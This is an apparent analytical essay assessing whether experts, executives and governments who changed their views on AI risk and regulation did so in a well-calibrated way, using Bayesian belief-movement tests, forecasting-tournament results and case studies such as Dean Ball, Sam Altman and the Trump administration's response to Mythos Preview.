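| Hinton | 2015: human-level AI no sooner than 2070 | 2023: much sooner, and dangerous | PaLM and GPT-4 | Free to speak after leaving Google |
| Bengio | Before 2023: decades or centuries away | 2023: years or decades; pause training | ChatGPT and successors | Colleagues moving at the same time |
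| Robinson | Before 2024: mostly hype | 2024: powerful; supports legislation | His own use of ChatGPT | Big companies opposed the bill |
| Smith | 2023: language models can't destroy us | 2026: fears AI-designed viruses | Coding agents | Bad mood, by his own account |
| Forum writer | Before 2026: doubted a near-term loss of control | 2026: feels the risk is real | The Hugging Face incident | Already active in AI safety |
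| Ball | 2024: against S.B. 1047 | 2025: for S.B. 53 | o1-preview | A much lighter bill; talks with its backers |
| Amodei | 2025: transparency laws | 2026: power to block releases | Mythos Preview | Company interest; a more willing Congress |
| Altman | 2023: licensing | 2025: prior approval "disastrous" | None | Stronger competitors; a new administration |
| Britain | 2024: promises binding rules | 2025: no bill; institute renamed | None | Growth and relations with Washington |
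| Newsom | 2024: vetoes S.B. 1047 | 2025: signs S.B. 53 | None | A much lighter bill |
| US Senate | June 2025: draft moratorium on state laws | July 2025: removes it, 99 to 1 | None | Children, musicians and states' powers |
| Trump administration | 2025: repeals Biden's order | June 2026: voluntary review, then export controls | Mythos Preview | Quarrel with Anthropic |

Eight of the 12 cases rest at least partly on a named capability observation. In five of those, the earlier statement was about how powerful or dangerous AI was, not about rules. The other three are Ball, Amodei and the Trump administration, and only Ball was a regulation skeptic who was not running a company or a government. His case is the closest to a skeptic changing sides because of evidence, though the bill changed as well as the evidence.

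All eight moved toward more worry or stricter rules. Altman and Britain made the clearest moves toward lighter rules, while talking about competition and security. Nobody on the list became less worried because a model disappointed them, although Ball lowered his expectations slightly after o1. This may be because models improved so much in these years, or because of who gets onto such a list.

### Why converts are a poor sample

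Suppose 1,000 people follow AI policy closely. Over three years, 50 of them become much more supportive of regulation, 50 become much less supportive, and 900 don't change their views. If someone who grows alarmed has a 20% chance of writing about it or giving an interview, and someone who grows calmer has a 4% chance, the public will hear from ten people who grew alarmed and two who grew calmer. A reader would see five people move toward regulation for every one who moved away, even though average opinion had not changed.

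Those percentages are invented, but there are reasons to expect a gap. Alarm makes news, and people who think they have seen a danger often feel a duty to warn others, while people who stop worrying tend to lose interest in the subject. There is also a bias in the other direction, because employees of AI companies may be unable to speak openly about their fears, and Hinton left his job before doing so.

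The sample is also skewed toward famous people, because reporters follow Turing Award winners and chief executives, whose knowledge and interests are unlike those of a typical legislator or policy researcher. People are selective about the reasons they give. "I saw what the model could do" sounds better than "my party changed its mind" or "my company lost its lead", so a count of eight in 12 probably overstates how often evidence was the main cause.

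Studies that follow a fixed group avoid much of this problem because they also count people who don't change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, eight weeks of debate closed only about a fifth of the gap between the doubters and the worried participants. Stories of famous converts would suggest far more movement, though the period was short and the question was about risk.

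A similar panel could track opinions on AI rules. Researchers could draw 200 names at random from everyone who testified or published on AI policy in 2023, and ask them every January to rate the same two draft laws, one requiring transparency and one requiring a licence. Panel members would also say which events of the past year had affected their ratings, before knowing how the others had replied. Because the drafts would stay the same, a lighter bill could not explain a changed rating, as it might in the cases of Ball and Newsom.

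## Were the changes well calibrated?

Eight of the 12 people and governments in the table named a capability observation as a reason for changing position. That alone doesn't make their changes sensible. Four tests help tell a good change from a bad one.

1. The person named the observation, preferably before it happened or soon afterwards. Otherwise nobody can weigh it.
2. The observation was improbable on the person's old view. Someone who already expected it has little reason to move.
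3. The change was about as large as the likelihood ratio warranted. This also depends on the new view, because a freak result that neither view predicted supports neither.
4. Later events supported the new view.

People usually apply only the fourth test, and it is the easiest to misuse.

### Why one good outcome proves little

Suppose two people see a neighbour's curtains closed at noon and revise their probability that the neighbour is away. One moves to 60%, which is correct, and the other to 99%. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the neighbour is away, the first person's penalty is 0.16 and the second's is 0.0001. When the neighbour is home, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.98. Over many such days the first person averages 0.24 and the second 0.39, but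 a comparison based on a single day would favour the second person 60% of the time.

A change of mind about AI can usually be checked against only one outcome. Geoffrey Hinton's view of when human-level AI will arrive, for example, can be tested only once. Views about laws are even harder to check, since nobody may ever learn whether S.B. 53 prevented an accident.

### How much a rational person's estimate should move

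*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a way to check changes of mind without deciding how much each piece of evidence should have changed the person's probability, *p*. It compares movement and uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The reason is visible in a single step:

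(new − old)² − fall in uncertainty = (2 × old − 1) × (old − new)

Before looking, a rational person expects their new estimate to equal the old one on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. For example, looking at the curtains moves the estimate from 20% to either 60% or just under 3%, and the expected movement and the expected fall in uncertainty are both 0.069.

If the answer eventually becomes known, uncertainty ends at zero, so expected movement over the whole path must equal the starting value of *p*(1 − *p*).

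Suppose that in 2023 someone gives AI a 20% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by 2030. They raise this to 35% when reasoning models appear, cut it to 30% after a disappointing release, raise it to 60% when AI solves harder problems, and reach 100% when it solves the famous one.

| Change in estimate | Size of the change | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 35% to 30% | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
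| 30% to 60% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 60% to 100% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Total movement | | 0.275 |

The starting uncertainty was 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so this person moved about 1.7 times as much as a rational person would on average. This doesn't prove overreaction, because 0.16 is an average over all the ways events could have gone. Someone who stayed at 20% until the answer arrived would have a movement of 0.64 if AI solved the problem and 0.04 if it didn't, which average 0.16 when weighted by 20% and 80%.

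The chance that a rational person's movement reaches *M* is at most their starting uncertainty divided by *M*. For a movement of 0.275 that limit is 58%, so the path is quite ordinary. To reject it at the usual 5% level, we would need a movement of 3.2, or about 2.2 with a sharper version of the limit. A movement of 2.2 is roughly six swings between 20% and 80%.

A single path of estimates can never show that someone moved too little. Suppose a person gives a 50% chance to ten years without a major AI incident. Each quiet month raises that estimate by a fraction of a point. If the whole decade is quiet, total movement (the sum of squared changes) is only about 0.002, against an expected 0.25. This happens to a rational person half the time. In the other half, an incident occurs and the estimate drops by 50 points or more. A skeptic whose view has changed only slightly over three years may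 therefore be stubborn or rational.

The method is more useful with many questions. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) applied it to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a personal habit. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount.

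The limits on movement apply only to probabilities, which public figures rarely state. They can't be used for an average score on a scale, because we can't tell whether a change in the score is large without knowing how widely the possible outcomes range.

### What forecasters got wrong

Unlike interviews, forecasting tournaments record people's probabilities before the event. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers' report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute), covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025.

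| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. Each of the four outcomes was two to four times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were independent, the combined likelihood ratio would be about 65. They are far from independent, since one surprise about the general pace of AI would produce all of them, so the true ratio is between about 3 and 65. Even the low end passes the second test. Anyone who shared the superforecasters' expectations in 2022 should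 have noticed by 2025 that AI was moving faster than they had thought.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The participants weren't cautious about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and it cost $7.50.

Individual participants also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, though the formula had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. A skeptic who predicts a slowdown on AI benchmarks therefore needs a specific reason for it.

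The tournament also compared people's short-run accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. So whether someone foresaw the Olympiad result shouldn't affect how much we trust their view on extinction. This finding is weak, though, because the gap between the most and least accurate groups was small and a real link would have been hard to detect.

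More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

### Does constant upward revision show under-reaction?

The institute's newer panel has since raised its expectations. In mid-2025 its members forecast how much AI would matter by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. They answered again nine months later, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared the replies of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

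A panel member who expects to add another 0.4 by next spring should add it now, by conservation of expected evidence. So a long run of upward revisions would be a warning sign that members were updating too slowly.

One upward revision is too short a record to judge calibration. Although the average rose, only about 15% of the participants revised upward by more than a point, and 11% revised downward by more than a point. The 264 people also read much the same news, so their revisions are closer to one observation than to 264.

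Even a long run of upward revisions can be well calibrated. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance each year that AI progress will stall. They will raise their forecast slightly each year it doesn't, and cut it sharply in the year it does. They should be able to say how large that cut would be.

The panel's forecast of time horizons gives clearer evidence of under-reaction. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that a model could complete with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, less than three weeks later and before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, which was already close to both year-end forecasts.

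Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original long-run estimate. METR's January estimate of about 131 days would have given almost six hours by December. The panel seems to have relied on the older, slower trend even though the newer one was available. Its median expert also gave even odds that models would reach eight hours by 2030. Naam's comparison of METR's chart with company records implies that the chart put OpenAI's agents at nearly nine hours by this autumn.

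In biology, forecasters underestimated how soon models would match expert virologists on a written test and overestimated what novices with AI could do in a laboratory. A skeptic who was wrong about how quickly benchmark scores would rise may therefore still be right that AI's effects will come slowly.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) suggests one reason for this pattern. It found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI news consists mostly of weak signals, with an occasional strong one, so someone could overreact to every product launch, with excitement or boredom, and still fall behind the trend.

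### Dean Ball's change

Ball does better than most on the first test, because he named o1-preview in his 80,000 Hours interview and had reacted in print to the scheming tests soon after they appeared. His record is less clear-cut because he first used o1 to argue against model-based rules.

He probably passes the second test too, though he gave no probabilities. In the interview he said that he had used o1 a little and soon realized how quickly its abilities would increase. He had earlier objected to S.B. 1047 because he lacked confidence about the exact nature of the catastrophic risks.

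His change wasn't an overreaction, but its size is harder to assess because S.B. 53 requires so little. On the figures used earlier, a reporting duty is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk of catastrophe above 0.05%. Someone could have put the risk well above that both before and after o1-preview, and supported S.B. 53 throughout. His move from opposing a heavy bill to supporting a light one is therefore consistent with a large change in his estimate of the danger, a small one or none.

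On the fourth test, his most striking prediction concerned the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025 he said that AI could solve it without any new architecture, using search and stronger versions of the existing reasoning models. Less than a year later, AI had a proof. In October 2025 a play-money market, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, showed an 86% chance of no proof by 2028, 3% for AI alone and 8% for people working with AI. These figures are weak evidence of informed opinion, because only about 20 people had traded and the rules required publication in a prestigious journal. Ball gave no date or percentage, but if his view implied a 50% chance of a proof involving AI by 2028, the proof would favour that view over the market's by about 4.5 to 1.

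Ball was right about how far the ability would reach but only partly right about the method, since the proof involved more human guidance than he had described. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Levent Alpöge steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

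In hindsight, his initial enthusiasm about o1's training method was closer to the truth than his later, slightly lower expectations. But a single outcome doesn't show whether a change was well judged, so the correction wasn't necessarily a mistake.

He himself made one weak argument from outcomes when he said that rejecting S.B. 1047 had done little harm because no catastrophe had occurred that the bill would have prevented. Only about 14 months had passed since the veto. On the earlier figures for quiet years, that favours the relaxed view over the worried one by only about 1.3 to 1.

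Mythos arrived in 2026, roughly when he expected, so he had little reason to change his view of the law. He proposed a voluntary "kick the tires" arrangement for testing models and discussed it in an episode listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. The episode also covered whether licensing like the drug regulator's is inevitable.

### Sam Altman's changes

Altman moved against licensing between 2023 and 2025, while AI was improving faster than most forecasters had expected. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that he told the 2023 hearing government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" systems. Two years later the systems were much more powerful, and he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). If the growing power of AI was the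 reason for licensing, further growth should have strengthened the case for it.

Altman could still have been consistent, because a licence removes less risk when competitors are close behind, as DeepSeek-R1 was by early 2025. That would have been a good observation to cite, but he said only that America's lead was not large. He named no finding about AI's abilities, so his change fails the first test and the other three can't be applied.

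Altman's position changed after 2025. On 29 July 2026 he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026). This is compatible with his opposition to mandatory approval, since a federal law need not require it. In September he said that OpenAI would slow AI down without waiting for Congress, and named two ways in which AI could go very badly (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). He described development as "walking a narrow middle path" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

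A company leader's public position is poor evidence for anyone else, because business interest could explain it about as well as honest belief. The September statement is somewhat more informative if OpenAI does slow down, because slowing down is expensive. Researchers could check by comparing the time between the company's major releases before and after September 2026.

### The Trump administration's swings

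The administration entered 2026 with what Rinehart calls a staunchly pro-innovation stance. It identified Mythos as the evidence that changed its position, and Mythos was certainly improbable on its old view. But it was surprised partly because it had not been paying attention. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview's skill at exploits was about seven months ahead of the trend, so an official who had followed the trend would have expected a similar model by the end of the year. That official would have had reason to speed up preparations already under way, but much less reason to change direction.

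The changes do poorly on the third test. Officials moved from a hands-off policy to cutting off access to two models in about ten weeks, then restored access 18 days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Rinehart points out that Anthropic was vague about what had changed technically.

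Suppose the officials' confidence that the public should not have these models was 5% in March, 80% on 12 June and 20% on 30 June. Movement, the sum of the squared changes, would be 0.92, against a starting uncertainty of 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95). A rational person would move that much at most about one time in 20. These percentages are invented, and the comparison assumes the question stayed the same. If Anthropic's promises made the models safer, both decisions could have been right.

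Nobody outside the administration can tell, because it had set no thresholds in advance. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House's earlier intervention on Mythos was not based on concrete thresholds. Without them, nobody can say whether the next model deserves the same treatment.

Trump's own statements in the autumn can't be scored for calibration either, because he gave no probabilities and cited no evidence, and several of the statements address different questions. On the day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", ABC News reported that he insisted he was not downplaying the risk.

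The administration was right to start paying attention. There is no public evidence that the later reversals followed anything new about the models.

### Alarms from 2023 that did not come true

People who worried in 2023 should face the same tests as skeptics. Most of their warnings had no date. Altman told the Senate that year, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (quoted by thezvi), which no event could contradict. The pause letter that Bengio signed included no date for harm, so it can't count as a failed forecast. But developers did not pause, and they have since released many stronger models without a known catastrophe, so signatories who privately expected disaster from the next generation of models should have become less worried.

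One of the two warnings that came with dates was about the 2024 election. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman called AI manipulation of voters a significant concern for that election. Kapoor and Narayanan later reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. No one has shown that persuasive AI fakes decided the American election, and people who expected them to should have lowered their estimates of this danger.

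In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might supply the missing steps that keep many people from carrying out a biological attack. No such attack is known, but he was warning about what AI would make possible, and that forecast held up somewhat better. The laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no significant help for novices, but in September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic training. Amodei leads Anthropic, so an outside evaluation would be much stronger evidence.

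A warning can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. Someone who warns of events with a 20% chance should be wrong four times in five. That person will be wrong three times in a row 51% of the time, compared with about 86% for someone who warns of events with only a 5% chance. Three straight failures are therefore 1.7 times as likely for the second person, and ten are 5.6 times as likely. Supporters of regulation who have issued one or two mistaken warnings have lost little credibility, but they should keep track of how many of their warnings fail.

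### The other cases

Hinton and Bengio both pass the first two tests. GPT-4 surprised people who thought human-level AI was decades away, and the tournament's figures suggest that well-informed forecasters were also underestimating AI at the time. Both researchers changed their views before the forecasters did, and progress since 2023 has supported them on timing. That doesn't make their views on danger more reliable, because in the tournament, accuracy about progress was no guide to risk.

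Robinson's case is similar on a smaller scale. If most claims about AI were hype, a chatbot would be unlikely to play a debating opponent well, and models have kept improving since then.

Noah Smith's change is more doubtful. Coding agents are strong evidence that AI can do long tasks on a computer, but he became afraid mainly of engineered viruses. Writing software and growing viruses take different skills, and forecasters who saw the laboratory trial slightly lowered their estimate of the risk. His fear depends on automated laboratories that would make hands-on skill unnecessary, so he would learn more from the number of such laboratories that accept orders without checking their customers than from another coding benchmark.

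The Effective Altruism Forum writer already accepted the arguments for AI risk. The incident was not very improbable on that view, so it called for little change. There is also no earlier probability to compare with a later one.

Whether Amodei's change was well calibrated depends on which of his two accounts is right. If the first is, the change was large for a model seven months ahead of trend, but if the second is, his estimate of the danger may not have changed at all.

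| Who | Named an observation? | Improbable on the old view? | Change the right size? | Supported by later events? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes | Yes | Probably, on timing | Yes, on pace | Good on timing; danger can't be judged yet |
| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Probably, on timing | Yes, on pace | As for Hinton, and not independent of him |
| Robinson | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, on ability | Good on hype; the law he backed never took effect |
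| Smith | Yes | Partly | Doubtful | No known attack | Reasonable direction, doubtful size |
| Forum writer | Yes | Not very | No numbers | Too recent | Can't be judged; a change of feeling |
| Ball | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, on ability | Best supported; the law's effect is unknown |
| Amodei | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Can't be judged; two accounts of the old view |
| Altman | No | – | – | – | Can't be judged as a response to capability evidence |
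| Britain | No | – | – | – | Can't be judged; other motives fit better |
| Newsom | No | – | – | – | Can't be judged; the bill changed |
| US Senate | No | – | – | – | Can't be judged; the vote was about other issues |
| Trump administration | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Evidence is secret | Right to take notice; reversals unexplained |

Some of these gaps could still be filled. California's first summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will give a little evidence on whether Ball and Newsom were right to back S.B. 53. The administration could publish what it knew in June about Mythos. No later disclosure about AI would help in judging Altman, the Senate or Britain, because they never said which finding would have led them to decide differently.
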